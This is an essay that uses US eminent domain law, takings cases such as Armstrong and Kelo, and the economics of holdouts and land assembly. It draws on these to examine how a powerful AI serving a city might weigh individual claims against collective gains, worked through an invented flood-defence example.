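# Individual claims and collective goals in powerful AI, examined through the law of eminent domain

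## What is a taking, and why compare a powerful AI to a government that takes property?

Eminent domain is the power of a state, or of a body the state authorises, to take property without the owner's consent. Governments use it mostly to get land for roads, railways, utilities and public buildings. The name goes back to the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, who wrote in 1625 that a state may use, and even destroy, its subjects' property for public ends, but must then compensate them. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution also requires compensation. Its final clause, known as the Takings Clause, reads: "nor shall private property be taken for public use, without just compensation". A taking is a government act that seizes property, occupies it, or restricts its use so severely that the clause requires payment.

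An AI system serving a whole city or country would face the conflict that eminent domain law exists to settle. Some of the plans that do the most total good achieve it by taking something from a few people, such as a house, the use of a plot of land, a quiet street, or even a part of someone's body. A collective optimizer, a system that simply picks the plan with the best total result for a population, has no separate reason to consider who bears the losses. American courts have worked on that problem for about a century and a half, at least for property, and their decisions are public.

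### The clause and its neighbours

The Constitution does not expressly grant a power of eminent domain. *The Takings Clause of the Constitution* (Congressional Research Service, 2023) recounts how the Supreme Court inferred the power in *Kohl v. United States* (1875) from the rule against taking property without payment, which implies that a government may take property if it pays. Officials still generally need a statute that authorizes the taking. Before the federal government condemns (formally takes) land for an interstate highway, the state must ask it to, the Secretary of Transportation must find that the state cannot get the land in time by itself, and the state must agree to cover a share of the cost.

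In the clause, "private property" includes land and also things such as leases and trade secrets. "Taken" covers outright seizure and some acts that leave the owner in possession. "Public use" limits the purposes for which the government may take property, though US courts now read it broadly, as public purpose. "Just compensation" normally means fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller, which leaves out any special attachment the owner has to the place. The clause defines none of these terms. *Uncompensated Takings*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, points out that the Supreme Court has described property in ways that are hard to reconcile, and that the set of cases in which the government must pay can therefore grow or shrink. A machine given only the clause's twelve words as a rule would be missing most of the law.

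Who starts the case also matters. In direct condemnation, the government goes to court to acquire the property and in effect admits that it owes the owner something. In inverse condemnation, the owner sues, claiming that the government has taken property without acknowledging it. The owner has to notice the loss, recognize it as a taking and find a court to hear the claim. A resident harmed by an AI's plan could be in the same position if the plan listed the harm to her as an ordinary side effect.

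Taxation also leaves people with less than they had, but it carries no duty to compensate, since a government that paid back every tax would have no revenue. The usual difference is that a tax collects money under a general rule, while a taking picks out a particular thing that belongs to a particular person. But collecting a tax can also involve a taking. In *Tyler v. Hennepin County* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a Minnesota law that let a county sell a home for unpaid taxes and keep the proceeds beyond the debt, and held that this was a "classic taking". In *Pung v. Isabella County* (2026), the Court held that after a fairly conducted tax sale, the former owner gets only the auction price minus the debt, even if the house would have sold for far more on the open market. One of its reasons was that an owner who owes tax can generally keep the house by borrowing against it, or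 can sell it first and pay the debt. An owner whose house stands on the route of a new road has no similar way to avoid the taking.

The police power is the general authority to regulate for health, safety and welfare. A rule against storing explosives in a cellar limits what a householder can do at home, but nobody expects the city to pay compensation for it. For decades the Supreme Court held that this sort of regulation was not a taking, but since *Pennsylvania Coal Co. v. Mahon* (1922) it has accepted that a rule can go "too far" and become one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's reason, in a passage reprinted in Oregon State University's *The Takings Clause*, was that people naturally stretch the exception for regulation further and further "until at last private property disappears". The same worry applies to a capable AI, which could probably produce a plausible safety reason for almost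 any restriction.

### The questions a court asks

When an owner claims a taking, a court must decide, in order, whether the owner has an interest that the law protects, whether the government took it, whether it did so for a public use, and what compensation is just. Compensation comes last because the earlier answers may show that none is owed, or that the government had no right to take the property even if it paid.

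The facts of the U.S. Supreme Court case *Armstrong v. United States* (1960) followed this sequence. A shipbuilder named Rice defaulted on a contract to build 11 boats for the navy. The government used an option in the contract to take over ten unfinished hulls and the materials on hand, and moved them to shipyards in other states. Rice had not paid its suppliers, and Maine law gave them a lien, which is a right to collect what they were owed from the hulls and materials themselves. The suppliers could have enforced the lien against a private buyer, but not against the United States, whose property is immune from suit.

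The government first argued that the suppliers had nothing to lose because its own claim on the boats came ahead of theirs. The justices disagreed, since Rice had spent about $198,000 and the government had advanced only about $141,000, so a sale might have left something for the suppliers. Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Court, then found that the government had taken the liens, because the suppliers held a valuable right before the transfer and nothing after it, and the government benefited directly from their loss. The Court needed to mention public use only in passing, and it sent the question of value back to the lower court.

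Black concluded, in a sentence that judges and scholars have quoted ever since, that the clause is meant to stop government from "forcing some people alone to bear public burdens" that the public as a whole should carry "in all fairness and justice". Because the navy's boats served the whole public, the public should pay for the materials in them through the treasury.

The *Armstrong* principle is better at explaining why a government should pay than at identifying when it must. Black conceded that not every government injury to property is a taking, and that courts find it hard to separate takings from "consequential" losses, which are incidental to lawful acts and which the owner must bear. Justice John Harlan, writing for three dissenters, thought the suppliers' loss was consequential because the government had made a contract and acquired title without ever exercising eminent domain.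 Both sides agreed that the liens were valuable property, but they disagreed about whether the government had taken them. Still, the principle concerns how costs are distributed, which a total leaves out. Two plans can have the same total costs and benefits even if one spreads its costs over a million taxpayers and the other puts them all on a few households.

### Three ways to protect a claim

Claims differ in strength. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) supplied the standard legal vocabulary for describing how they differ. The paper begins with Taney, who owns a cabbage patch, and Marshall, who is bigger and wants a cabbage. Unless the state steps in, Marshall gets it. The law must therefore first decide who has the "entitlement", which may be to a cabbage, to silence, or to clean air. It must then decide what kind of protection the entitlement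 gets, and the paper distinguishes three rules for this.

Under a property rule, anyone who wants the thing must buy it from the holder at a price the holder accepts. If Marshall wants Taney's house, Taney may name his price or refuse to sell. Under a liability rule, someone may take or destroy the thing without the holder's consent by paying a value that a third party sets. Eminent domain lets the government take Taney's house this way, even if he would have asked for more. Under an inalienability rule, the law forbids the transfer even when both sides want it, as when Taney tries to sell the house while drunk.

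The same house falls under all three rules, depending on who wants it and how they try to get it. An AI told only that the house belongs to Taney would still need to know whether his ownership gives him a veto or only a right to payment, and against whom. Eminent domain replaces the veto with a right to payment. Calabresi and Melamed defend this mainly by arguing that having to bargain with every owner can block a project that would have left everyone better off.

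### An AI that ranks whole worlds

The scheme assumes a state strong enough to restrain Marshall, but much writing on AI risk is about an agent like Marshall that nobody can restrain. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks what would be wrong with such an agent. Clippy is a thought-experiment AI whose sole aim is to fill the universe with paperclips, and which uses people and their belongings as raw material. Carlsmith argues that the worthlessness of paperclips is only part of the problem, because a utilitarian who wanted only to maximize total pleasure would, given enough power, also use the atoms in human bodies for something that produced more pleasure.

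Both agents act on a ranking of whole worlds from worse to better, which philosophers call an axiology. Carlsmith remarks that axiology "is no respecter of boundaries". The ranking covers the entire world, including what happens in your backyard, and it usually gives no weight to the fact that the backyard is yours. He grants that one could write an axiology that valued keeping boundaries for its own sake, but says this is rare in practice.

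Carlsmith contrasts this with the norms that let people with different values live side by side. Boundary norms concern whether the divisions between people work as they should, so that exchanges are consensual, nobody steals, and each person has some space of her own. "Meddling preferences" concern what somebody else does within his rightful space. Carlsmith imagines a law-abiding sect of humans who spend their own money on paperclips and stack the boxes in their garages. A welfare maximiser would want to correct them, just as it would want to move a neighbour from bad television to Mozart. A liberal asks whether they are breaking laws or hurting anyone and, if not, leaves them alone.

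Carlsmith thinks boundaries may sometimes be crossed. Owning a living room doesn't give someone the right to torture a child in it, and he notes that the accepted reasons for crossing a boundary often involve stopping another violation inside it. He doesn't claim to have a complete ethic, and he leaves open whether one may tax rich paperclip-lovers to help a crowd of poor people who prefer staples.

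Eminent domain falls into that open area. A government that wants Taney's land for a road wants it because other people would benefit. It has no view on how he lives, so it is not meddling, and it is not rescuing anyone from him. Carlsmith's contrast does not decide such cases, and the law of takings is one place where a broadly liberal society has repeatedly had to decide them.

A powerful AI with a public mission would be in roughly the same position as a government that takes property. It would be acting for many people, it would be stronger than the person in its way, and it might well be the one estimating what that person's loss is worth. Eminent domain law provides questions for such an AI to use, which opposing lawyers have tested in argument, and a record of failures to learn from. American officials used eminent domain to push Black owners out of places where white neighbours did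 not want them, as at Bruce's Beach in California, and to take property from Japanese Americans whom the government was holding in camps during the Second World War. People with other aims were able to use a power meant for the public good, and there is no obvious reason why an AI's version of that power would be safe from the same misuse.

The most obvious limit of the comparison is that the clause binds governments. It originally bound only the federal government but now covers the states through the Fourteenth Amendment. According to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Takings Clause*, states still largely define property rights. If a private company's AI seized a house, the company would be committing a more ordinary wrong, and offering a fair price would not make the seizure eminent domain. If a city council condemned the house on an AI's advice, the council would be the taker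 and existing law would apply to it. The analogy is most useful when the AI itself acts or decides which plans the council sees.

Legality does not settle ethics either, as the tax-sale case from Isabella County shows. Officials had valued the Pung family's house at $194,400. The county auctioned it for $76,008 over a tax bill of about $2,242, and the buyer resold it within 18 months for $195,000. According to Justice Clarence Thomas's separate opinion, a tribunal had already ruled that the family did not owe the extra tax, but the assessor charged it again. The U.S. Supreme Court nonetheless ruled unanimously that the Constitution did not entitle the family to the house's market value. It left open whether the county's procedure had been fair and said that judging whether tax sales are good policy was not its task. *Supreme Court Issues Terrible Takings Decision in Pung v. Isabella County*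 (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law professors' blog with libertarian leanings, calls this the Court's worst takings decision in a long time. Even if that verdict is too harsh, an AI could follow the ruling exactly and still treat a family badly.

### The flood plan

The flood plan is an invented example for comparing different kinds of loss. Suppose that a city on a river asks a powerful AI to design its flood defences and to give every resident's welfare equal weight. The AI finds a plan that would protect the city better than any alternative. The plan would clear 40 houses for an embankment, ban building on 300 lots so that floodwater has somewhere to spread, and put loud pumps beside 25 homes. It would also use the rare antibodies in one resident's blood to make a treatment for a water-borne disease that floods there spread.

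A ranking of whole outcomes counts all of these losses together, and the lives and property saved outweigh them. The court's questions distinguish between them. With the 40 houses, nobody doubts that the owners have a protected interest or that the city would be taking it, so the dispute is about purpose and compensation. The owners of the 300 lots keep their land and lose only the right to build, and the city will call the ban a safety rule. The neighbours of the pumps lose no land, because the city builds on its own. They must first show that the law protects their quiet at all, and then that its loss is more than "consequential". The antibodies are hard to fit under even the first question, since property seems the wrong word for what the resident stands to lose. If a liability rule covered them, the city could draw her blood over her objection and pay her compensation.

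## Why not require everyone's consent?

The city could avoid most of these questions by never taking anything from a resident who objects. For the embankment, it would make each of the 40 households an offer and build only if all of them accepted. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, a property rule would protect every claim. No household would end up worse off in its own judgment, and the AI would not have to estimate what a home is worth to the people who live in it.

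The standard economic objection to requiring everyone's consent is that it lets a single household stop a project that needs every parcel, such as an embankment that can't hold back a river if it has a gap. Suppose each owner would accept the city's offer with probability 0.95, and the owners decide independently. The chance that all 40 accept is 0.95^40, or about 13%. The economists Kominers and Weyl, in *Holdout in the Assembly of Complements*, run the same calculation for 100 owners and get less than 1%. To have an even chance of getting all 40 owners to accept, the city would need an offer that each would accept with probability 0.983.

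Real neighbours talk to each other and often want similar things, so their decisions aren't independent, and unanimous agreement is probably somewhat more likely than the 13% the formula gives. But they would have to be very like-minded for a city to plan its flood defences on the expectation that everyone would agree.

### Bluffing and meaning it

An owner whose refusal blocks a project of this kind is called a holdout, whatever the reason for refusing. Suppose the city offers two owners $450,000 each, and both refuse. One would sell for $400,000 but asks for $2 million because he knows the city needs his lot. The other is a widow who has lived in her house for fifty years and would turn down even $2 million.

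Kelly (2006), in *The Public Use Requirement in Eminent Domain Law*, argues that the central difficulty in the holdout problem is distinguishing owners who refuse to sell in order to get a higher price from owners who value their property at more than the offer. Lawyers and economists have long assumed that there is no practical way to do this, so they tend to use "holdout" for anyone who refuses. Kelly's example is New London, Connecticut, where a development corporation wanted ninety acres and nine owners would not sell. They may have been after a higher price, or the corporation may have offered less than their homes were worth to them.

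The economic case for a forced sale is much stronger against the bluffer than against the widow. The bluffer loses only the extra money he was holding out for, and the sale saves a project that would benefit everyone else. Forcing the widow to sell her house could destroy more value than it creates. An AI that treated every refusal as a negotiating tactic would be assuming that the harm it was supposed to weigh didn't exist.

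Requiring everyone's consent can block a purchase even when no seller is bluffing. In Kominers and Weyl's calculation, the buyer names one final price to each seller, so nobody gains by bluffing. The 5% who refuse are, in Kominers and Weyl's words, "genuinely stubborn".

### Why cleverer offers don't solve it

For large groups, the city generally can't do better by replacing one fixed offer with a more sophisticated scheme, as Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) proved in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*. They consider a yes-or-no decision to which everybody must agree. Each person privately knows what a yes would be worth to them, and one person's value carries no information about another's. Under mild further conditions, the probability that the group says yes to a worthwhile project falls towards zero as the group grows. They also give an example in which everyone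 knows that the project is worthwhile and the probability still goes to zero. The result covers any arrangement in which each person can opt out and no money comes in from outside.

Suppose, for example, that the lowest price each of the 40 owners would accept is between $300,000 and $500,000, with every figure equally likely, and that the site is worth $18 million to the city. The owners' prices will add up to about $16 million, so the sale is almost certainly worth making. But if the city splits its $18 million equally, it offers each owner $450,000. About a quarter of owners would turn that down, and the chance that all 40 accept is about 1 in 100,000. To give each owner even a 95% chance of accepting, the city would have to offer $490,000 each, or $19.6 million in total, more than the site is worth to it.

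The city could pay each owner a different price, but it would have to learn from the owners what each would accept, and they have a reason to exaggerate. In a group of 40, one owner's extra $50,000 is unlikely to decide whether the deal fails, so she risks little by asking for it, and the other 39 can reason the same way. To remove this temptation, the city has to pay an owner who asks for little nearly as much as one who asks for a lot. Kominers and Weyl (2010) conclude in *Concordance among Holdouts* that without coercion, a buyer must pay each owner close to the highest value that any of them could place on their property.

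The problem goes away if the project is valuable enough. If the site were worth $25 million to the city, the city could pay every owner $500,000 and start building. But this works only if every owner would sell at some price, and an owner like the widow may not. A taxpayer subsidy would also help. It would bring back some compulsion, because taxpayers can't opt out, but it would spread the burden thinly over the whole public, much as the *Armstrong* principle recommends.

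The result doesn't apply to every part of the flood plan. If 200 of the 300 lots would hold enough water, the city can buy the right to build from whichever 200 owners accept its offer. Kominers and Weyl show that in a large group, such a purchase succeeds as long as the share of owners willing to sell is at least the share the buyer needs. The resident with the rare antibodies might ask a very high price or refuse altogether, but she is a single seller, not a group that must be coordinated, so this argument gives the city no reason to override her.

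Forcing a sale doesn't always improve matters when agreement fails. Kominers and Weyl point out that a private developer who can force sales will be drawn to places where owners value their homes above the official price, since the developer doesn't pay the difference. An AI that kept costs down by looking for land with a low market value could make the same mistake without being greedy. *Private takings*, which models developers who get land through eminent domain, finds that forced sales are better than voluntary ones only when the holdout problem is severe. When sales can be forced, owners lose their bargaining power and invest in their property less efficiently.

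### Can AI agents bargain their way out?

The traditional excuse for force is largely that bargaining with hundreds of people is slow and expensive. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were cheap and easy, a polluter and a neighbour could reach a deal that left both better off, without a regulator. Séb Krier, who works on frontier AI policy at Google DeepMind, thinks AI could bring this much closer. *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, an essay he wrote in a personal capacity, describes a world where everyone has an AI agent that knows their preferences and negotiates for them. A deal that now takes $10,000 in legal fees might then cost pennies in computing. A family with an asthmatic child could charge diesel trucks more to use their street, and the trucks' agents would pay or find another route. A developer who wanted to build something ugly would have to find a price that every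 homeowner accepted.

This looks promising for the 25 homes beside the pumps. One household may mind the noise only at night, while another works from home and would rather have it then. A third might accept noise at any hour in exchange for a new kitchen. Their agents could work out a timetable and a set of payments that a public meeting would never find. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues add that agents can start negotiations earlier and run many at once, because their time costs so little. They also expect agents to make practical some market designs that used to demand too much information from people. They leave open whether people would be better off overall.

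But Mailath and Postlewaite's result would hold even if bargaining were fast and inexpensive, because each owner knows her own price and can gain by overstating it. An agent loyal to her will overstate it on her behalf. Shahidi and colleagues themselves expect consumers' agents to withhold information to get better prices.

Making bargaining easier may even make honest prices harder to discover. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, a 1984 paper that models a negotiation between parties who don't know each other's valuations, finds that information comes out faster when the parties lose more by waiting. Those who stand to gain most are the most impatient, so they settle first, which reveals how much they value a deal. An agent that can haggle for months with almost no effort has no such reason to settle quickly. The model is simple and isn't about AI, so it only gives a reason to doubt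 that easier bargaining would reveal honest prices.

Bargaining can also fail even if everybody knows everybody's price. *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (2025) describes an example with several parties in which any deal among some of them is unstable, because someone left out can always offer one of them better terms. The result is "endless recontracting". Coase thought such examples did little damage to his practical point, and he may have been right about human beings, who tire of bargaining and stop. Barry, Hatfield and Kominers argue in *Coasean Keep-away* that the costs of reaching a deal can be high even when the parties are few and can communicate freely.

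Krier anticipates that an owner might demand an exorbitant price, and proposes a voluntary bargaining club in response. Each homeowner privately enters the lowest price they would accept, and software turns these into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer to the developer. Krier argues that owners then have reason to be honest, because overstating their price risks losing the deal and, since everyone gets the same clearing price, wouldn't increase their payment.

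It is hard to see how this works when the developer needs every house. A common price that satisfies everyone has to be at least the highest minimum any owner will accept. Among the 40 owners in the flood example, that will typically be about $495,000, which brings the total to $19.8 million. The deal then fails even if everybody is honest, and the most demanding owner can still push the price up by overstating her minimum. If the club settles on $450,000 instead, about ten owners get less than they said they would accept. Either they are free to leave, and the project fails, or the club is forcing them to sell.

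Krier also suggests that a coalition that vetoes a project should pay for the benefits that others lose. For the embankment, that would be about $2 million, the difference between what the site is worth to the city and what the owners would accept. Having to pay that much would leave a household with little practical ability to refuse.

### Finding out what people would accept

The city's AI could instead estimate the lowest price each owner would accept. It might read an owner's messages, look at her debts and see how often her grandchildren visit. If its estimates were good enough, the value she places on her property would no longer be private information, and Mailath and Postlewaite's result would not apply.

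Discovering the widow's price this way would itself be an intrusion, before she had agreed to anything. It would also let a city that knew everyone's lowest price offer only that and keep the whole gain from the project. The lowest offers would tend to go to people who were ill or behind on their mortgages. Shahidi and colleagues worry about something similar in hiring, where an employer might infer a pregnancy from vitamin purchases and offer a lower salary. Even an accurate prediction that someone would sell for $430,000 doesn't mean she has consented to a sale.

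Krier thinks the privacy problems are manageable with cryptographic tools that let agents communicate and combine preferences without exposing the personal data behind them. Those tools would keep the widow's diary from the city, but they wouldn't by themselves ensure that her agent reported her true price. The city would have to insist on an agent that did so even if she didn't want it to, and that agent would in effect be working for the city.

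### Going round the house

An AI planner may be more useful for finding routes that don't need every owner to sell. Kominers and Weyl compare two ways in which sellers can compete. In one, the buyer can choose between parcels at each point, as when a road can bend around a farm. In the other, the buyer can choose among several complete sites but needs every parcel in the chosen site. The table applies their set-up to the embankment, assuming that the owners decide independently and that the pieces connect whichever lots the city buys.

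| What the city can choose from | Chance of success if each owner accepts with probability 0.95 | If each accepts with probability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed line of 40 lots | 13% | 0.01% |
| Two possible lots at each of 40 points | 90% | 20% |
| Three possible lots at each of 40 points | 99.5% | 73% |
| Ten separate lines of 40 lots each | 75% | 0.1% |

Local choice helps far more than a longer list of complete plans. It also means nobody has to distinguish the bluffer from the widow, because the embankment goes past both of them. A human engineer might draw up three or four alignments, whereas a capable AI could check a very large number and estimate what each detour would cost. A city that wanted to force a sale could reasonably be required to show that its AI had done this first, and what the best detour would have cost. Some sites have no substitute, though. Kelly mentions a town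 where only one hill is suitable for a telephone mast.

### Buying in secret

Private developers often avoid the holdout problem by hiding the project. Kelly describes a double-blind system, in which the owners, and usually the buying agents, don't know that anyone is assembling a large site. An owner who thinks she is selling one ordinary house has no reason to demand an inflated price, and one who values her house above the offer keeps it. Harvard University bought fourteen parcels for $88 million in this way. Disney gathered about 3,000 acres in northern Virginia for a theme park and kept its buyers from knowing about one another.

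Kelly concludes that private developers seldom need eminent domain, while governments often do, because a democracy has to discuss its plans in public. An AI could in principle run hundreds of secret purchases for the city at once, but it would have to hide the flood plan from the people the plan was meant to protect. They could not object until the city already owned much of the land. Kominers and Weyl object that if secret buying becomes common, every seller will suspect that her land is part of something bigger and ask for more, spreading the cost of holdouts to ordinary house sales. Secret buying also fails when the plan needs one particular line of houses and one of the owners sincerely won't sell.

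### Letting the neighbours decide together

Heller and Hills (2008), in *Land Assembly Districts*, propose giving neighbours a collective right to accept or refuse a developer's offer when the only reason for forcing sales is that too many people own small pieces of the land. A land assembly district would work rather like a condominium. If the owners accepted the offer, they could share in the gains from the project.

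If the embankment needed the consent of four-fifths of the 40 owners rather than all of them, and each would accept with probability 0.95, the chance of success would rise from 13% to more than 99.9%. Kominers and Weyl cite Philip Hoffman's argument that industrialisation came to Britain before France largely because Britain required only four-fifths of owners to agree to combine their land.

The drawback is that up to eight owners can lose their homes against their will. A vote also gives every owner equal weight, regardless of how much each stands to lose. If 32 owners each gained $10,000 from a sale and eight each lost $100,000, the sale would pass and leave the group $480,000 worse off. Although a district reduces 40 negotiations to one, the group and the developer can still bluff each other until the project fails.

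Kominers and Weyl try to do better with a family of schemes they call Concordance. Before the sale, an authority fixes each owner's share of any proceeds, perhaps from assessed values. Each owner then reports the least she would accept for her property. If the buyer's offer at least equals the total of these reports, the sale goes ahead and the owners divide the money according to their shares. In the version Kominers and Weyl prefer, an owner whose report changes the outcome pays a tax equal to the harm she causes the others.

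In their example, two owners have equal shares and a buyer offers $1,000. One owner values her land at $100 and the other values his at $950, so the total is $1,050 and there should be no sale. If the first owner lied and reported zero, the total would fall to $950, the sale would go through, and she would receive $500 for land worth $100 to her. But the second owner would lose $450, because he would receive $500 for land worth $950 to him. The tax would charge her for that loss, which is more than the $400 she would gain by lying.

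This protects the group from selling for less than the land is worth to it, but protects each member only approximately. According to Kominers and Weyl, an owner gets an unbiased estimate of her value, based on the information available about the group. Such an estimate would miss the widow's attachment to her house, so it gives her little protection. Kominers and Weyl also warn that schemes with taxes of this kind may be especially open to collusion, and that payments in and out may not balance. AI agents could spare owners the calculations, but they might also make collusion easier to organise.

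### Naming your own price

Under a self-assessed price, the owner declares what her house is worth and pays a yearly tax on that figure. In the usual version, she must also sell to anyone who offers that price. Krier suggests a tax along these lines, named after the economist Arnold Harberger, to discourage ransom demands. In his example, a homeowner who says her property is worth $10 million to block a development has to pay tax on that amount.

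The city would need everyone's declarations before anybody knew where the embankment was going. An owner who thinks a purchase is unlikely will declare a low price to save tax, but one who has just heard about the embankment will declare a high one, because a year's tax at 1% on $10 million is $100,000 and the sale might bring in the full $10 million. An AI that could predict the route for one owner could therefore undermine the system for the rest.

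Even when it works as intended, the tax falls hardest on people who are attached to their homes and have little money. Suppose the widow's house would fetch $400,000 on the market and she would not leave it for less than $2 million. At a tax rate of 1%, she can declare the market value, pay $4,000 a year and risk losing the house to the first buyer who wants it, or she can declare her true value of $2 million and pay $20,000 a year to stay.

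## Which purposes are public enough to justify taking?

None of these schemes reliably gets all 40 households to agree, so a city that needs every lot may end up forcing some to sell. The Takings Clause allows this only for "public use". A road or a fort easily qualifies. Cases are harder when a government takes land from one private owner and gives it to another because it expects the public to gain. The leading decision on such transfers is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), whose opinions also review the earlier cases.

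### From slum clearance to a car factory

*Berman v. Parker* (1954) concerned a district of Washington, D.C., where about 5,000 people lived and 64.3% of the dwellings were beyond repair. Congress had approved a plan to condemn the whole district, use part of it for streets and schools, and sell or lease the rest to private developers. A department store owner objected that his building wasn't a slum, and that the government was taking from one businessman to benefit another. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him. Justice William O. Douglas wrote that planners could treat the district as a whole, and that once a legislature had declared the public interest, its judgment was "well-nigh conclusive".

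Michigan's highest court went further in *Poletown Neighborhood Council v. Detroit* (1981). General Motors wanted a site for an assembly plant, and Detroit cleared a working-class immigrant neighbourhood of more than 4,000 people to provide one. The city did not have to show that Poletown was a slum. The court accepted the promise of about 6,000 jobs as a public purpose and required only that the benefit be "clear and significant". One dissenter warned that no home or shop would now be safe from a buyer with a more productive use for the land.

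In Hawaii, the state and federal governments owned nearly 49% of the land and 72 private landowners held another 47%, so many families owned a house but rented the ground under it. A state law let a public authority condemn the ground and pass it to the tenants. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *Hawaii Housing Authority v. Midkiff* (1984). The land stayed in the same private use and only its owner changed, but the justices held that breaking up a land oligopoly was a public purpose. They would uphold any taking that was "rationally related to a conceivable public purpose".

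Michigan's supreme court later overruled *Poletown* in *County of Wayne v. Hathcock* (2004). A county wanted 19 more parcels for a business park beside Detroit's airport and forecast 30,000 jobs. The court refused, and said it would allow a transfer to a private owner in only three situations. The first is a project such as a railway, which can't exist unless somebody can compel owners along the route to sell. The second is a transfer in which the public keeps control over how the new owner uses the property. In the third, the reason for taking the land lies in the land itself, as with a dangerous slum, rather than in the buyer's plans for it.

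### The plan for Fort Trumbull

New London, the Connecticut city from Kelly's example of holdouts, had just under 24,000 residents in 1998 and an unemployment rate nearly double the state's. In 1996 the Navy had closed a research centre in the Fort Trumbull neighbourhood that had employed more than 1,500 people. When the drug company Pfizer announced a $300 million research facility next door, the New London Development Corporation, a private nonprofit, planned a waterfront hotel, shops, marinas, offices and about 80 new homes for the surrounding area. Officials expected the plan to bring more than 1,000 jobs and higher tax revenue. The city council approved it in 2000 and let the corporation condemn land in the city's name.

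Most owners sold. The nine who refused owned 15 properties. Susette Kelo had moved to the neighborhood in 1997 and prized her house for its view of the water. Wilhelmina Dery had lived in hers since she was born in 1918. Nobody claimed that any of the properties was in poor condition. Four were on land planned for offices, and the other 11 were on a small parcel that might be used for parking or to support the park or the marina in some other way. Under the plan, a private social club on the office parcel would stay, but the homes of three of the owners there would be demolished.

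The trial judge blocked the taking of the 11 properties because their future use was too vague. Connecticut's supreme court voted four to three to allow all 15 takings, and in 2005 the U.S. Supreme Court agreed, five to four.

### Five votes to four

Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, started from two undisputed points. A city may not take one owner's property solely to give it to another, even if it compensates the first owner, but it may take land for a private railway that has to carry everyone. New London's plan fell between these cases. Stevens rejected the idea that the public must be able to use the land, partly because judges would have to decide how many people needed access and at what price. States had also long allowed takings for private mills, mines and irrigation ditches. Stevens found it enough that the plan served a public purpose, and he saw no principled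 way to treat economic development as less public than slum clearance or land reform.

As a fallback, the owners argued that the city should have to show with "reasonable certainty" that the benefits would follow. Stevens rejected this too, because judges would be replacing officials' forecasts with their own, and no builder could start until a court had predicted whether the project would succeed. He also declined to examine whether the city needed each lot. States remained free to set stricter limits on their own takings.

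Justice Anthony Kennedy joined the majority but wrote separately about pretext, meaning a public reason that covers for a private favour. He thought a court should strike down a taking if the evidence clearly shows that officials meant to favour a particular private party and that the public benefits were "only incidental or pretextual". New London's taking passed this test because the state had committed money before anyone knew who most of the private beneficiaries would be, and officials had reviewed several plans and picked the developer from a group of applicants. Kennedy left open the possibility of a tougher standard for transfers where the risk of hidden favouritism is especially high.

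Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who had written the *Midkiff* opinion, dissented. She accepted takings for public ownership and for railways, utilities and similar businesses that serve everyone. She also accepted some private transfers if the existing use of the property was doing harm, as the Washington slum and the Hawaiian oligopoly were, but Kelo's house harmed nobody. O'Connor argued that almost any lawful use of land does the public some incidental good, so a forecast of such benefits could justify almost any transfer. Nothing would prevent a state from "replacing any Motel 6 with a Ritz-Carlton". She thought only a careless official would fail Kennedy's test, because the developer's profits and the city's tax revenue would come from the same buildings and nobody could separate them.

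Justice Clarence Thomas wanted to restore the requirement that the government own the property or that the public have a legal right to use it. He noted that more than 97% of the people removed by the *Berman* project, which the looser rule had allowed, were black. Of the families of known race that urban renewal displaced between 1949 and 1963, 63% were nonwhite. Thomas expected development takings to fall hardest on poor communities as well, since their land is less often in its most lucrative use and they have the least political influence. Even an unprejudiced AI could repeat that pattern if it measured a neighbourhood's value by what the land could earn.

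### What New London got

The development that justified the condemnations fell through. Pfizer closed its campus in 2010, and *Fort Trumbull, New London, Connecticut*, a project page from the renamed development corporation, Renaissance City Development Association, lists the site as engineering offices for the submarine builder Electric Boat. The public works made more progress, and by 2008 the area had most of its new streets, a riverside walk and a pump station to deal with chronic flooding. A 197-unit apartment building has since gone up on a former commercial and waste-disposal site nearby, according to EPA's *Howard Street Apartments* (2023).

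Kelo's house survives because its supporters moved it to another part of town. Its old lot was still vacant in July 2025, when an eminent domain lawyer photographed it for Inverse Condemnation's *Kelo site Ft Trumbull* (2025). The city had just dedicated a recreation centre costing about $42 million. CT Examiner's *New London Opens Rec Center to a Burst of Emotion* (2025) reports that the centre stands next to the taken land. A developer has approval for 500 apartments on the peninsula and had expected to start building in early 2025. Over 20 years, the city will give the developer nearly $6.5 million in tax breaks and expects about $18 million in tax revenue from the project.

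Ilya Somin, a law professor who has written a book against the decision, argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *New London Gives $6.5 Million in Tax Breaks to Developer* that even a successful housing project wouldn't vindicate the takings. The land lay empty for nearly twenty years, while the old owners would have gone on living there and paying taxes. He is probably right about New London, but the empty lots have several possible explanations. Five months after the ruling, *After Eminent Domain Decision, Disputed Project Goes Nowhere* (Chavan, 2005) reported that the public outcry had partly paralysed the project and that investors were wary of building on land people saw as a symbol. A state flood permit also limited housing. The state capped the peninsula at 84 homes, then at 104, and only much later at 604 (Penney, *New London approves Fort Trumbull apartment, garage projects*).

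Although one famous failure can't establish how development takings usually turn out, it does undermine the majority's confidence in careful planning. According to Planning Magazine's *‘Kelo’ Revisited* (2025), it later emerged that leaders of Pfizer and the development corporation had sketched out the winning blueprint in advance. The record of reviewed alternatives and elaborate procedure that reassured Kennedy may have been partly for show.

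### The laws that followed

More than 40 states changed their laws after the ruling, according to Planning Magazine. *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Challenge to Infamous Kelo Eminent Domain Decision* (2025) puts the number at 47 and credits the reforms with limiting the damage. It was published by the Institute for Justice, the libertarian law firm that represented Kelo. Some states let only elected bodies condemn land, some required a supermajority vote, and some raised the payment to owners. The most common change was to ban takings for economic development but still allow them for "blight", meaning run-down or dangerous property.

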